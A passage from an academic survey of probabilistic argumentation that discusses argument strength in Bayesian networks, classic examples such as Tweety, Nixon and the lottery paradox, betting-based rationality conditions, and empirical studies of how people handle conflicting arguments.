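If strength is the probability of the conclusion, the argument for the crime is stronger than its own subargument for the motive. This is because the probability that the suspect committed the crime includes the 5.6% chance that he did so without a motive. Prakken attributes the difference to the longer argument combining two pieces of evidence, but both probabilities already depend on both pieces. If strength is instead the probability that all of an argument's statements are true, a longer argument cannot be stronger than its subargument, because it contains every statement in the subargument.

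The last two rows show a related weakness of the conclusion-based definition. It assigns the same strength to two arguments with conflicting claims about the motive, because it ignores how each argument gets from its premises to its conclusion.

The 0.889 also does not measure how well the report supports the motive. The report alone raises the probability of a motive from 0.05 to only 0.24. Much of the remaining increase comes from the DNA match, which makes guilt more likely, and a guilty suspect probably had a motive. Timmer and colleagues therefore also consider the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the premises are if the conclusion is true with how probable they are if it is false. For the report this is 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. The ratio measures how much the premises change the probability of the conclusion, so a conclusion can have support and still be improbable. In their example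 about a skidding car, the evidence supports the claim that the driver was not speeding with a ratio of about 2.8, but does not make the claim probable.

### Weighing the evidence inside one argument

Suppose we learn that the suspect has an identical twin. Timmer and colleagues add this fact to the premises of the existing argument, whereas ordinary argumentation would treat it as a counterargument. The conclusion then holds "because or despite" the premises. The DNA match no longer helps to distinguish guilt from innocence, so the probability of guilt falls from 0.936 to 0.128 and the argument for innocence wins with a probability of 0.872.

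The argument that leaves out the twin still gives guilt a probability of 0.936, higher than 0.872. Choosing the argument with the highest probability would therefore favour an argument that ignores evidence. Timmer, Meyer and colleagues avoid this in *Explaining Bayesian Networks using Argumentation* with a rule that an argument defeats any other whose evidence is a subset of its own.

Even when all arguments use all the evidence, we must consider their structure when comparing their strengths. In the case without a known twin, the argument that the suspect had a motive, with a strength of 0.889, attacks the argument that the suspect committed the crime without one, with a conclusion-based strength of 0.936. If we compare only these totals, the attack fails and we accept both arguments, although they contradict each other about the motive. But the attack targets the subargument for "no motive",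 which has a strength of only 0.111, so it succeeds. Prakken shows that we cannot make this correction in an abstract graph, because it does not distinguish an attack on a final conclusion from an attack on a subargument.

Merging the evidence also makes it harder to explain what each piece contributes. In *Explaining Legal Bayesian Networks Using Support Graphs*, Timmer, Meyer and colleagues examine a case in which Jack is accused of stabbing Lulu. The branch from the DNA match through the identity of the blood has a likelihood ratio of 498. The branch for Jack's presence near Lulu's house has a higher ratio, 594, but it relies on both the same DNA match and a witness, and a reader cannot tell from the ratio how much of the support comes from each. *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks* (2021) addresses a similar problem by measuring the effect of each inference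 step and using that measure to decide when to break a complex argument into simpler ones.

### The penguin, the Quaker and the smoke

Most people have a few general rules with rough probabilities rather than a Bayesian network, so it would be convenient to calculate an argument's strength from those rules and let the stronger argument win. Prakken gives three examples of what can go wrong with this method.

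Suppose 90% of birds can fly and 80% of penguins cannot. Tweety is a penguin, so the probability that Tweety can fly is 20%. All penguins are birds, so learning that Tweety is a bird adds nothing to what we know. The more specific rule about penguins therefore has to take precedence over the rule about birds. Comparing the percentages alone would make the argument that Tweety is a penguin, therefore a bird, and therefore can fly look stronger than the argument that Tweety is a penguin and therefore cannot fly.

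Specificity does not settle whether Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican, was a pacifist, because neither group contains the other. Suppose 800 of 1,000 Quakers are pacifists and 9,000 of 10,000 Republicans are not, and that 100 people belong to both groups. Both percentages stay the same whether all 100 are pacifists or none are. The two rules therefore allow any value from 0 to 1 for the relevant probability, P(pacifist | Quaker and Republican). For this reason, Prakken considers regarding both arguments as defensible just as rational as preferring the one with the higher percentage.

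Even without a counterargument, the probabilities of the inferences in a chain may not determine the probability of its conclusion. Suppose we infer from a report of smoke that there is smoke, and from the smoke that there is a fire. The report is correct with probability 0.9, and 80% of all smoke comes from fires. The probability of fire given the report could still be close to 0 if the observer lives opposite a theatre with a smoke machine.

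Prakken deals with such chains by assuming that, once we know the conditions of a rule, nothing else we know affects the probability of its conclusion. In the example, this means that the source of the report makes no difference to whether the smoke comes from a fire. The probability that all the argument's statements are true is then the product of the strengths of its rules, each of which is a conditional probability:

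strength = P(smoke | report) × P(fire | smoke) = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

The probability of fire could be higher, because there could be a fire without smoke. The product also distinguishes arguments that reach the same conclusion from the same premise. For example, Bart is Dutch, so he presumably likes cycling, so he is presumably healthy. Another argument reaches the same conclusion through swimming instead of cycling. The two arguments can differ in strength because their rules can differ in strength.

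An argument's strength falls quickly as its chain of rules gets longer. Two rules with a strength of 0.7 each give an argument with a strength of 0.49, even if nothing attacks it. This is one reason internal strength violates several of the conditions on belief.

The independence assumption is a default, and a counterargument can show that it is false. People who live in Denmark usually speak Danish, but English-speaking university employees who live there usually do not. Applying the general rule to such an employee assumes that the job makes no difference, which the specific rule contradicts. Prakken proves that the assumptions behind conflicting arguments are always jointly inconsistent in this system, where every fallible rule has a strength above 0.5. Comparing 0.9 with 0.75 in the Danish case would therefore mean comparing numbers from two incompatible probability distributions.

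For this reason Prakken distinguishes internal strength, which depends only on the argument itself, from dialectical strength, which takes all the probabilities from a single consistent distribution. If conflicts are also settled by dialectical strength, an argument with a dialectical strength above 0.5 belongs to every extension. This guarantee is useful but requires the information that was missing for Nixon. Internal strength can be computed from the rules alone, and can still show that an accepted argument depends on a long and doubtful chain of inferences.

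### Systems that start from assumptions or rules

Other systems begin with probabilities for assumptions or rules and derive the status of conclusions from them. The landlord's case about the broken window shows how they differ. Suppose that the neighbour, who blames the storm, is reliable with probability 0.8 and that a passer-by, who blames the tenant, is independently reliable with probability 0.5.

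In the system that Haenni, Kohlas and Lehmann published in 2000, an argument for a hypothesis is a set of assumptions that, together with the known facts, entails the hypothesis. The degree of support for the hypothesis is the probability that the assumptions entail it, given that they are consistent. The two witnesses cannot both be reliable if "reliable" means that their testimony is true, so the system excludes that case, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, leaving 0.6. The support for the storm is then (0.8 × 0.5) / 0.6, or about 0.67, and the support for the tenant's guilt is (0.2 × 0.5) / 0.6, or about 0.17. The remaining 0.17 is the probability that neither witness is reliable, in which case neither hypothesis is supported.

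Dung and Thang's probabilistic version of assumption-based argumentation also puts the probabilities on assumptions. Each possible world is a set of assumptions, which determines the arguments that exist in it, but here a possible world can contain a conflict. If both testimonies are present and attack each other, grounded semantics leaves both undecided. The storm argument is therefore accepted only when the neighbour's testimony is present without the other, which has probability 0.4. The probability that the argument against the tenant is accepted is only 0.1.

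The values 0.67 and 0.4 differ because the assumptions can be read in two ways. If they mean that the testimony is true, the two witnesses cannot both be right, and we should exclude the case where both assumptions hold. If they mean that a court has reason to take the testimony seriously, both can hold and the conflict is real. Prakken classes Dung and Thang's system with the constellations approach because its worlds can contain different graphs, even when the uncertainty comes from a doubtful premise inside an argument.

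ProbLog is a programming language in which facts have probabilities. Each selection of facts gives an ordinary logic program, and the probability of a conclusion is the total probability of the selections from which it follows. *Understanding ProbLog as Probabilistic Argumentation* proves that ProbLog is an instance of a form of probabilistic argumentation built on assumption-based argumentation. This makes it possible to explain ProbLog's results with arguments and to give its programs other semantics.

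ProbLog also combines separate arguments for the same conclusion. If the argument from Bart's cycling works with probability 0.6 and the argument from his swimming independently works with probability 0.5, the probability that he is healthy is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The number on a rule is the chance that the rule applies, not the conditional probability of the conclusion given the rule's premises, which is higher when another rule can produce the same conclusion.

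Fan (2022), in *Probabilistic Deduction*, treats the numbers on rules as conditional probabilities and looks for a joint distribution that satisfies all of them. Such a distribution may not exist. For example, if P(p | q) = 0.9 and P(q) = 0.9, then p and q are both true with probability 0.81, so P(p) cannot be 0.8. There may also be many distributions that fit. If P(fire | smoke) = 0.8 and P(smoke) = 0.9, the probability of fire can be anywhere from 0.72 to 0.82. A closed-world assumption, under which a statement is false unless some rule supports it, gives 0.72. Maximum entropy divides the 0.1 probability of no smoke equally between fire and no fire, which gives 0.77.

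One of Fan's examples is about university admission. A student who studies hard gets good exam scores with probability 0.8, and a student with good scores gets a place with probability 0.7. Other rules concern intelligence, laziness and extracurricular experience. The system first calculates probabilities for the statements, such as 0.735 for hard study and 0.521 for admission. As in Prakken's definition, the probability of an argument is the total probability of the worlds in which all its statements are true. The argument from hard study through good scores to admission has probability 0.411, and the argument from high intelligence through good scores has probability 0.201. Multiplying the rule probabilities for the second argument would give 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21, so the steps are not all independent under the calculated distribution.

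An opposing argument is that a student without extracurricular experience does not get a place. Fan gives it a probability of 0.5, but the other published figures imply 0.685 × 0.7 ≈ 0.48. This argument and either argument for admission cannot both be true, so the probabilities of conflicting arguments are coherent without a separate condition. Fan also proves that, under the closed-world assumption and maximum entropy, the results match complete semantics when the rules come from an ordinary argument graph and all have probability 1.

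In Hunter and Potyka's 2023 work, the premises and conclusions of arguments are statements of conditional probability, such as the results of medical studies. Studies with incompatible results lead to attacks between arguments. A modeller can then evaluate the graph with Dung's semantics or with the epistemic approach. In the epistemic approach, a person could believe an argument to degree 0.7 when its conclusion is that a drug works for 40% of patients. The 0.7 would measure the person's belief in the argument, while the 40% is part of what the argument claims about the drug.

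### Why leave the meaning open?

A defender of abstract models can reply that they are useful because they leave open what an argument is and what its probability means. The same mathematics can be used for a lawyer who doubts a premise and for a television viewer who doubts a speaker but cannot explain why. A theorem about all probability functions on a graph holds in both cases. Prakken and de Winter accept much of this. They regard abstraction as indispensable because it lets researchers compare many logics through a few shared notions and prove results about large classes of systems.

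They object that many abstract models are less general than they look, because these models assume, for example, that all arguments are independent or open to attack. They also point out that the original arguments are always available in realistic applications, so working only with the graph deliberately ignores information. That seems right for a court or a hospital. It is less convincing for the television viewer, who has heard the arguments but could not write down their rules and conditional probabilities. A single degree of belief may be the most detailed information anyone can get from her.

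Anyone who asks a person for the probability of an argument has to decide what question to ask. Prakken and de Winter discuss an experiment in which people rated their confidence that a car would halt, given an argument that its battery was not working. Their confidence fell when they saw a counterargument and recovered only partly when they saw a reply to it. But the question was about the conclusion, and confidence in a conclusion can change for reasons unrelated to the argument's merits. For instance, the counterargument may have made people think of other objections.

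Another way to answer the original objection is to let the nodes of the graph be statements. Prakken observes in *Philosophical reflections on Argument Strength and Gradual Acceptability* that researchers increasingly do this, often without making it explicit. "We should buy an SUV" can be one node, and "SUVs are very safe, and safety is very important to us" can be another that supports it. Each node can then have an ordinary probability, but the argument consists of both nodes and the link between them. Müller, Vesic and Yun (2026) also hold, in *Rejecting Arguments Based on Doubt in Structured Bipolar Argumentation*, that it is sometimes more natural to think about individual sentences. They allow a rational agent to reject an argument because of mere doubt, even if the agent could defend it, but they do not use probabilities.

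Prakken also treats probabilities on premises and rules as part of only one aspect of argument strength, inferential strength, which is how well the premises support the conclusion. How well an argument survives a critical discussion and how well it persuades are separate aspects. An argument that goes directly from p to q offers fewer points of attack than one that goes from p to r and then to q. But an audience that accepts only the two smaller steps will find the longer argument more persuasive. *An Abstract and Structured Account of Dialectical Argument Strength* (Prakken, 2024) measures how well an argument survives discussion by counting the ways opponents could successfully attack it if the graph grew. "Dialectical strength" here no longer means a probability from a single distribution, as it did in 2018, and most principles of argument strength in the literature fail for it.

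Hunter and Thimm can also answer Prakken's original objection, since they take P(A) to be the probability that A's premises and derivation are valid. But on that reading, whether two arguments can sensibly both have high probability depends on their content and on which part of an argument is attacked, and the graph does not record either.

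## Must belief in an argument fall as belief in its attackers rises?

Under the coherence condition, if B attacks A, P(A) can be at most 1 − P(B), whatever the arguments are about. Belief in A therefore has to fall only if it would otherwise exceed this limit. An agent who gives A a probability of 0.3 can raise B's probability from 0.2 to 0.7 without changing A's, but raising it to 0.8 means lowering A's to 0.2 or less. There is a betting argument that a rational agent must respect this limit, but some correctly calculated probabilities exceed it.

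### Bets on acceptance

In *On rationality conditions for epistemic probabilities in abstract argumentation*, Baroni, Giacomin and Vicig (2014) analyse and revise the conditions on belief using the theory of Bruno de Finetti, who treated probabilities as prices. As Thimm and colleagues explain it, P(E) is the price at which an agent would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays I(E), which is 1 if the event E happens and 0 otherwise. An agent who buys s tickets gains s(I(E) − P(E)), where a negative s means that the agent sells.

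Prices are coherent in de Finetti's sense if no combination of bets loses money in every possible case. For all events E₁, …, Eₙ and all stakes s₁, …, sₙ, they must satisfy

max ∑ sᵢ(I(Eᵢ) − P(Eᵢ)) ≥ 0,

where the maximum runs over the possible outcomes. If it is negative, the agent loses whatever happens.

Suppose that A attacks B, and that a ticket on each argument pays 1 if that argument belongs to the set finally accepted. This set must be conflict-free, so it cannot contain both arguments, and at most one ticket pays. An agent who prices the tickets at 0.7 and 0.6 is willing to buy the pair for 1.3, and would lose at least 0.3 by doing so.

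| Outcome | Tickets pay | Agent's gain |
|---|---|---|
| A accepted | 1 | −0.3 |
| B accepted | 1 | −0.3 |
| neither accepted | 0 | −1.3 |

The agent loses at least 0.3. Buying both tickets is a sure loss unless the prices sum to at most 1, which is what the coherence condition requires.

Similar bets justify other conditions if the outcome has to meet a stricter standard. A complete extension contains every unattacked argument. An agent who prices such an argument at 0.9 would sell a ticket for 0.9 and be certain to pay out 1, so the founded condition must hold. A stable extension contains A or at least one of its attackers. If the attackers are priced at 0.2 and 0.1 and A at 0.5, the agent would sell all three tickets for 0.8 and pay out at least 1. Optimism rules out these prices. With preferred extensions, the same bet is not a sure loss, because the outcome may leave out A and all its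 attackers. These conditions held automatically for probabilities on extensions because they follow from which outcomes are possible.

Probabilities can satisfy the graph's conditions and still guarantee a loss. In the cycle where A attacks B, B attacks C and C attacks A, the only justifiable probabilities are 0.5 for all three. But a conflict-free set contains at most one of these arguments, so buying one ticket on each costs 1.5 in total and pays at most 1. The coherence condition doesn't rule this out because it compares only two arguments at a time. If the outcome must also be admissible, none of the three can be accepted, and anyone who buys a ticket at a positive price loses money.

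The betting argument assumes that A and B cannot happen together, and de Finetti's criterion takes the possible outcomes as given. Suppose one argument is that a wall is red because it looks red, and its attacker is that the room has red lighting, so the wall's appearance is unreliable. If the tickets pay when an argument's premises are true, both can pay, and an agent can price both at 1 without risking a sure loss. If they pay when an argument is accepted, at most one can pay, so the prices can sum to at most 1. It is also unclear who could settle a bet on whether an argument deserves acceptance, unlike a bet on which treatment a patient chooses.

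Baroni, Giacomin and Vicig also extend the analysis to Peter Walley's theory of imprecise probabilities, in which the agent has separate prices for buying and selling. For two conflicting arguments A and B, an agent might buy a ticket on A for up to 0.3 and sell it for 0.7 or more, and buy a ticket on B for up to 0.2 and sell it for 0.6 or more. The maximum buying prices must sum to at most 1, because the agent could have to pay both for a return of at most 1. The minimum selling prices can sum to 1.3, because an opponent who bought both tickets at those prices would get back at most 1. An undecided agent can therefore allow that either argument may be quite credible without committing to a high probability for both.

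### Attacks that allow both claims to be true

Pfeifer and Fermüller (2023), in *Probabilistic interpretations of argumentative attacks*, apply de Finetti's criterion to weaker conflicts. They consider attacks between claims and interpret "F attacks A" to mean that A is probably false if F is true:

P(not A | F) ≥ t, for some threshold t above 0.5 and at most 1.

This also puts a ceiling on belief in A. If F is true, A has a probability of at most 1 − t. If F is false, A may be certain. Therefore

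P(A) ≤ (1 − t) × P(F) + 1 × (1 − P(F)) = 1 − t × P(F).

When t is 1, this is the coherence condition. In one of their examples, the claim that it will rain tomorrow attacks the claim that it will be sunny, and the probability that it will not be sunny if it rains is 0.8. If a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.7, sunshine can have a probability of at most 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44. The coherence condition would limit it to 0.3, because it ignores the possibility of both rain and sunshine on the same day. The upper limit on belief in the target still falls as belief in the attacker rises, but it falls more slowly when the attacker counts less strongly against the target.

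### An attack on an intermediate step

Prakken tests the conditions on arguments extracted from Bayesian networks, using the method of Timmer and colleagues. The strength of an argument is the probability of its conclusion given all the evidence. In the counterexample, E is the evidence, H1 is an intermediate hypothesis and H2 is the final conclusion. We can take H1 to be that a suspect had a motive and H2 that the suspect is guilty. There are two arguments:

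- The argument for guilt: E, so H1, so H2.
- The argument against a motive: E, so not H1.

The second attacks the first by denying H1. Prakken gives both a strength of 0.6, while the subargument from E to H1 has a strength of 0.4. These values are possible if guilt has a probability of 0.9 with a motive and 0.4 without one:

P(H2 | E) = 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.6.

The two strengths sum to 1.2, which violates coherence, and both exceed 0.5, which violates rationality. But they come from an ordinary probability distribution, so using them as prices for bets on the two conclusions cannot lead to a sure loss. There is a 0.24 probability that the suspect is guilty and had no motive, in which case both bets pay.

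The attack is indirect because the attacker's conclusion contradicts a step towards H2 but not H2 itself. An argument graph uses the same arrow for direct and indirect attacks. When one argument's conclusion is the negation of the other's, their strengths always sum to 1, as with "E, so H1" (0.4) and "E, so not H1" (0.6). The rational, coherent and involutary conditions therefore all hold for direct attacks.

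Prakken also considers arrows that represent only successful attacks, called defeats. An attack succeeds here unless the attacker is weaker than the subargument it contradicts. The argument against a motive defeats the argument for guilt, because 0.6 is greater than 0.4, so coherence still fails. The semi-founded condition holds for both attacks and defeats. The founded condition holds for attacks, because only the evidence has no attackers, and the evidence is certain. It fails for defeats, because the argument against a motive has no defeaters but has a strength of only 0.6.

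Prakken also reports, mistakenly, that the semi-optimistic condition fails. Every argument that makes an inference has an opponent that denies its conclusion, and their strengths sum to 1. The opponent of the argument for guilt has a strength of 0.4, which lowers the limit to 0.6, the argument's own strength. Other attackers can only lower it further. The condition also holds for defeats. If an argument has a strength above 0.5, any argument that defeats it has a strength of at least 0.5, so the lower limit is at most 0.5. If its strength is 0.5 or less, its direct opponent defeats it, which lowers the limit to the argument's own strength.

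According to Prakken, the violations arise because attacks can be indirect and because an argument can be stronger than one of its subarguments. Both features seem reasonable in probabilistic argumentation, so Prakken concludes that the conditions as a set are not minimum requirements for a well-behaved system.

The second feature depends on measuring an argument by its conclusion. If we instead use the probability that all its statements are true, as Prakken did in 2018, the argument for guilt has a strength of 0.36, because it requires both a motive and guilt. Its strength and its attacker's then add up to 0.96, so coherence holds. On this measure, coherence holds whenever an attacker's conclusion contradicts a statement in its target, because the statements in the two arguments cannot then all be true together. So the counterexample shows that we may believe both a conclusion and an objection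 to one argument for it, but not that we may accept the whole argument together with the objection. This guarantee does not extend to attacks on an inference, because all the statements in both arguments can be true, as in the example of the red wall.

### What people do with conflicting arguments

Polberg and Hunter, in *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, tested how well the conditions describe people's beliefs. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and excluded about half the entries using tests of language, attention and comprehension. This left 80 responses from 69 people, with 40 responses for each of two dialogues about flu vaccines. One was about whether hospital staff need the vaccine. The other was about whether the children's vaccine is safe, and the dispute depended on whether it contains mercury compounds.

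Each dialogue had five steps. At every step, participants rated their agreement with each statement on a seven-point scale or answered "don't know", explained their ratings, and said whether one statement was a reason for or against another. At the end, they said which statements they had known before. Polberg and Hunter converted the ratings into probabilities, from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 1 for "strongly agree", with 0.5 for "don't know". They compared these with four graphs: the one they had intended, the one each participant had described, that participant's graph expanded with reasons from their explanations, and the one participants described most often. For each condition, they calculated the proportion of steps at which each participant satisfied it, then averaged across participants.

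Participants generally satisfied the conditions that only prevent people from believing both sides of a conflict. Polberg and Hunter describe their results for rationality as similar to those of an earlier study, in which 78% of people's choices of arguments were conflict-free. Participants satisfied stricter conditions less often. In the first dialogue, they satisfied semi-optimism up to twice as often as coherence, so they assigned more belief than coherence allows. They rarely satisfied optimism, and they satisfied justifiability, which combines optimism with coherence, least often. They also did poorly on the founded condition, partly because few people chose the ends of the scale. They satisfied its weaker version, which only requires people not to disbelieve an unattacked argument, much more often.

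Dung's semantics fit participants' judgments less well than rationality alone did. Participants often rejected an argument without accepting any of its attackers, or rejected all of an argument's attackers without accepting the argument, because they relied on knowledge that was not in the dialogue. Most also used at least four different levels of agreement, whereas a labelling has three.

A high score does not always indicate good reasoning. The second dialogue was more technical, and more participants neither agreed nor disagreed with its statements. These neutral answers raised the scores for rationality, semi-optimism and the semi-founded condition, because a person who gives every statement 0.5 satisfies all three.

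Some apparent violations came from differences in interpretation. One participant agreed that hospital staff do not need flu shots, explaining that "They should not be required to", and also agreed that the shots would benefit them. The graph contains an attack between these statements, but this participant read them as compatible. People also disagreed about how the statements were related. The second dialogue ended with the statement that manufacturers had removed a mercury-based preservative from the children's vaccine more than 15 years earlier. Of the responses, 45% treated this as a reason against the claim that the vaccine is unsafe, and 25% as a reason for it. Some participants took the removal as an admission that the preservative had been harmful.

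The experiment also gives some evidence on whether belief falls when an attacker appears. In the first dialogue, the average change in belief was smaller than one step on the scale, and belief sometimes rose and sometimes fell when a new attacker appeared. Simpler texts have produced clearer effects. In an experiment by Cerutti and colleagues, which Polberg and Hunter review, a politician argued that independence would make a region's citizens poorer, and an expert presented a document showing the opposite. In this and similar stories, most participants sided with the second speaker. When the text included a challenge to the second speaker's evidence, most participants said they could not decide. Different people read the two versions, so the experiment did not track changes of mind. Outside knowledge mattered here too: some people distrusted both sides of a story about the weather because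 they considered all forecasts unreliable.

In a later experiment with 139 computer science students, Pfeifer and Fermüller replaced the claims with letters to remove the influence of outside knowledge. In one task, the students read that A attacks the claim "B and C" with a strength of 7 out of 10, and had to say how strongly A attacks B. The correct answer is at most 7, because anything that makes B false also makes "B and C" false. But the students rated the clarity of the tasks at only 4.9 out of 10 on average, and Pfeifer and Fermüller accept that this limits what they can conclude from the results.

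None of this evidence can refute the betting argument. If someone's prices guarantee a loss, the loss is just as certain when most people would accept the same prices. Good agreement with a condition also can't show that rational people have to satisfy it. The data are more useful for predicting beliefs. They suggest that a system that talks to people can usually assume rationality but should not assume that people will believe every unattacked argument. They also give a modeller a reason to ask about the content before treating a violation as an error. Polberg and Hunter call the study exploratory and its results indicative.

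### A lottery with three tickets

Several arguments can pass the 0.5 threshold although an agent never accepts them all together, and this is a problem even when the agent's probabilities are faultless. Suppose a fair lottery has three tickets and one prize. A₁ is the argument that ticket 1 will lose because two of the three tickets lose, and A₂ and A₃ are the same argument for the other tickets. Each has a probability of 2/3, and no two of them conflict, since any two tickets can lose together. All three arguments therefore pass the threshold, although one ticket has to win.

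The probabilities are good betting prices, because tickets on all three arguments cost 2 in total and pay exactly 2. If the graph contains only A₁, A₂ and A₃, it has no attacks, so the founded condition requires each argument to have probability 1. An agent who followed it would pay 3 for tickets that pay 2.

This is a small version of the lottery paradox, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg described in 1961. Raising the threshold does not solve it. *Probabilistic Acceptance* (2013) explains that any threshold below 1 fails in a large enough lottery. For a threshold of 0.99, 100 tickets are enough.

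We could try to repair the graph by adding the missing conflicts. Let B₁ be the argument that ticket 1 will win because tickets 2 and 3 will lose, and define B₂ and B₃ in the same way. B₁ attacks A₁, and it also attacks B₂ and B₃ because both assume that ticket 1 will lose. Each new argument has probability 1/3.

These probabilities are justifiable. The probabilities of A₁ and B₁ sum to 1, as coherence and optimism require. Those of B₁'s attackers sum to 2/3, which gives B₁ a lower limit of 1/3, equal to its probability. But the threshold still accepts A₁, A₂ and A₃ and rejects the rest. Dung's semantics does not allow this set, because none of its members attacks B₁. The preferred extensions are {B₁, A₂, A₃}, {A₁, B₂, A₃} and {A₁, A₂, B₃}, one for each possible winner. If each has a probability of 1/3, every A argument again has a probability of 2/3 and every B argument 1/3. The probabilities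 and the extensions are therefore consistent, and the contradiction comes from the threshold.

The trusting condition of Polberg, Hunter and Thimm would prevent this result, but only by excluding the correct probabilities for a fair lottery. It requires B₁ to have a probability above 0.5 because both of its attackers have probabilities below 0.5.

Philosophers disagree about what to accept in such a case. John Pollock, who developed an early argument-based theory of defeasible reasoning, held that we should not accept that any given ticket will lose. Grounded semantics also accepts no argument that a ticket will lose in the enlarged graph, since the grounded extension is empty. *Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning* (2013) shows that Pollock's framework is too cautious, because it accepts no proposition with a probability below 1. The proof divides a probable proposition into many cases,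 each improbable. The framework justifies rejecting each case separately. If all the cases but one are false, the original proposition becomes less probable, which defeats the argument for it.

Combining the rejections is the doubtful step, because each is probably correct but they are unlikely to all be correct. Refusing to combine them would save the proposition, but according to the paper it would also remove Pollock's distinction between the lottery and the preface paradox, in which an author believes every statement in a book but expects the book to contain an error. In *Generalizing the Lottery Paradox*, Douven and Williamson (2006) find a similar problem in a broad class of formal solutions, which turn out to imply only that a probability of 1 is enough for rational acceptance.

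Kyburg instead accepted that each ticket will lose but refused to infer that they will all lose. In *Rethinking the Rationality Postulates for Argumentation-Based Inference*, Prakken builds a position between Pollock's and Kyburg's into ASPIC+. The usual version requires us to accept everything that follows deductively from the conclusions we accept. Prakken keeps this requirement only for deductions that use at most one fallible argument, because a deduction from several combines their risks of error. The accepted conclusions may be inconsistent as a whole, but no two may directly contradict each other.

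The revised system can reject a deduction while accepting each of the arguments it uses. In Prakken's illustration, the fallibility of an argument is the number of uncertain premises it uses, and one argument is weaker than another if it has more than n additional uncertain premises. Suppose n = 0 in the three-ticket lottery. A₁ has one uncertain premise and B₁ has two, so A₁ prevails. The argument that tickets 1 and 2 will both lose has two uncertain premises, while the opposing argument, that one of them will win because ticket 3 will lose, has one, so the opposing argument prevails. The system therefore accepts that each ticket will lose but not that any two will. Here this matches applying the 0.5 threshold to each statement separately, since the probability that a given ticket will lose is 2/3 and the probability that two given tickets will both lose is 1/3.

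With n = 1, A₁ and B₁ are too close for either to count as weaker, so each defeats the other, and A₁ is accepted in some preferred extensions but not all. Prakken's own example has a million tickets and n = 600,000. The claim that a given group of tickets will lose is then accepted in all preferred extensions if the group has fewer than 200,000 tickets, in none if it has more than 800,000, and in some but not all if its size is between these. Nothing in the lottery determines n, and Prakken leaves finding a principled way to rank arguments to later work.

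Pfeifer and Fermüller's interpretation of attack also supports separating a conclusion from the claims that entail it. They prove that an attack on "A and B" need not be an attack on A or on B. In the lottery, the fact that one ticket must win attacks "all three tickets will lose" with strength 1, but it attacks the claim that any given ticket will lose with strength only 1/3, which is below any threshold they allow.

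Prakken notes that the paradox does not arise if acceptance is a matter of degree. An agent can give a probability of 2/3 to each ticket losing, 1/3 to any particular pair losing and 0 to all three losing, and use these probabilities to decide what to bet. The paradox arises only when the agent has to turn the probabilities into a list of accepted arguments. An epistemic graph could include the constraint p(A₁ ∧ A₂ ∧ A₃) = 0, but this would not change the list, because the correct probabilities already satisfy it.

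## When the interpretations disagree and whether one can replace another

The same numbers can be acceptable under one interpretation and irrational or impossible under another. Take the chain C → B → A from the metro example, where A is the proposal to take the metro home, B is the objection that there is a strike, and C is the reply that most trains are still running. Suppose someone assigns 0.5 to C, 0.6 to B and 0.8 to A without saying what the numbers measure.

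| What the numbers measure | What follows for C, B and A |
|---|---|
| Independent chances of being present | Acceptance probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.56 under grounded semantics |
| Degrees of belief | A violation of both coherence and rationality |
| Chances of being in the selected complete extension | Impossible, since the values must be 1, 0 and 1 |
| Intrinsic strengths | Possible or impossible, depending on what the arguments contain |

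If the numbers are the probabilities that each argument is present, we can use them to calculate the probabilities of acceptance. C has no attackers, so grounded semantics accepts it whenever it is present, with probability 0.5. It accepts B when B is present and C is absent, with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. It accepts A when A is present and B is not accepted, with probability 0.8 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.56.

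If the probabilities are beliefs, nothing needs to be calculated, but the conditions on belief apply. The probabilities of C and B sum to 1.1 and those of B and A to 1.4, so both attacks violate coherence. The attack from B to A also violates rationality, because both arguments are above 0.5.

The numbers cannot be selection probabilities. The only complete extension is {A, C}, so anyone who selects a complete extension must accept A and C and leave out B. A more permissive semantics with conflict-free extensions would not help, because the probabilities of A and B still could not sum to more than 1.

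Suppose an argument's intrinsic strength is the probability that all its statements are true. If B is the argument "there is a strike, so no trains are running", C contradicts its conclusion. B and C can then never both be wholly true, so their strengths cannot sum to more than 1, and 0.5 and 0.6 are impossible. If B states only that there is a strike, and A only that the metro is the quickest way home, the graph is the same, but all three arguments can be true at once and the numbers are possible.

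### Treating acceptance probabilities as beliefs

An agent who is unsure which arguments are present could adopt the results of the first calculation as beliefs. This replaces 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 with 0.5, 0.3 and 0.56. The sums for the two attacks are now 0.8 and 0.86, so the new beliefs are coherent.

This happens for the same reason that selection probabilities are coherent. Suppose the attack from X to Y is certain, meaning that every possible graph containing both arguments also contains the attack. The accepted set in each graph is conflict-free, so it never contains both X and Y, and their acceptance probabilities sum to at most 1.

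Riveret and colleagues prove this for their labellings, which include the label *off* for absent arguments. The proof holds even if arguments are not independent, but it requires each graph to have a single accepted set. The result fails under credulous acceptance, which can give two arguments that attack each other a probability of 1 each.

The acceptance probabilities violate foundation, which requires complete belief in any unattacked argument. C has no attackers, but its acceptance probability is only 0.5 because it may be absent. Riveret and colleagues prove a weaker rule for complete labellings: the probabilities that an unattacked argument is *in* and that it is *off* sum to 1. Optimism fails for a similar reason. It requires A to have a probability of at least 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, but A has 0.56. If we replace the 1 with A's probability of being present, the lower limit becomes 0.8 − 0.3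 = 0.5, which A meets. This corrected limit holds whenever the accepted set is stable in every possible graph, because a present argument is then rejected only if an accepted argument attacks it.

The translation also discards information. The 0.44 probability that A is not accepted consists of a 0.24 chance that A is present but defeated by B and a 0.20 chance that nobody puts A forward. A's supporters would need to respond differently to these two cases, but a belief of 0.56 doesn't distinguish them. If we keep only the three separate probabilities, we also lose the fact that A and B are never accepted together. An agent who believes A to degree 0.56 and B to degree 0.3, and treats them as independent, gives the pair a probability of 0.168 rather than 0.

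Applying the 0.5 threshold to the new beliefs makes A *in*, B *out* and C *undecided*. This is not a complete labelling, because C is undecided despite having no attackers, and B is out despite having no accepted attacker. Every possible graph has a grounded labelling, but thresholding the averages of those labellings does not produce one here.

Coherence itself can fail when attacks are uncertain. In an example from Polberg and colleagues, A may attack B:

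| Possible graph | Probability | Grounded extension |
|---|---|---|
| A and B, with the attack | 0.09 | {A} |
| A and B, without the attack | 0.81 | {A, B} |
| A alone | 0.01 | {A} |
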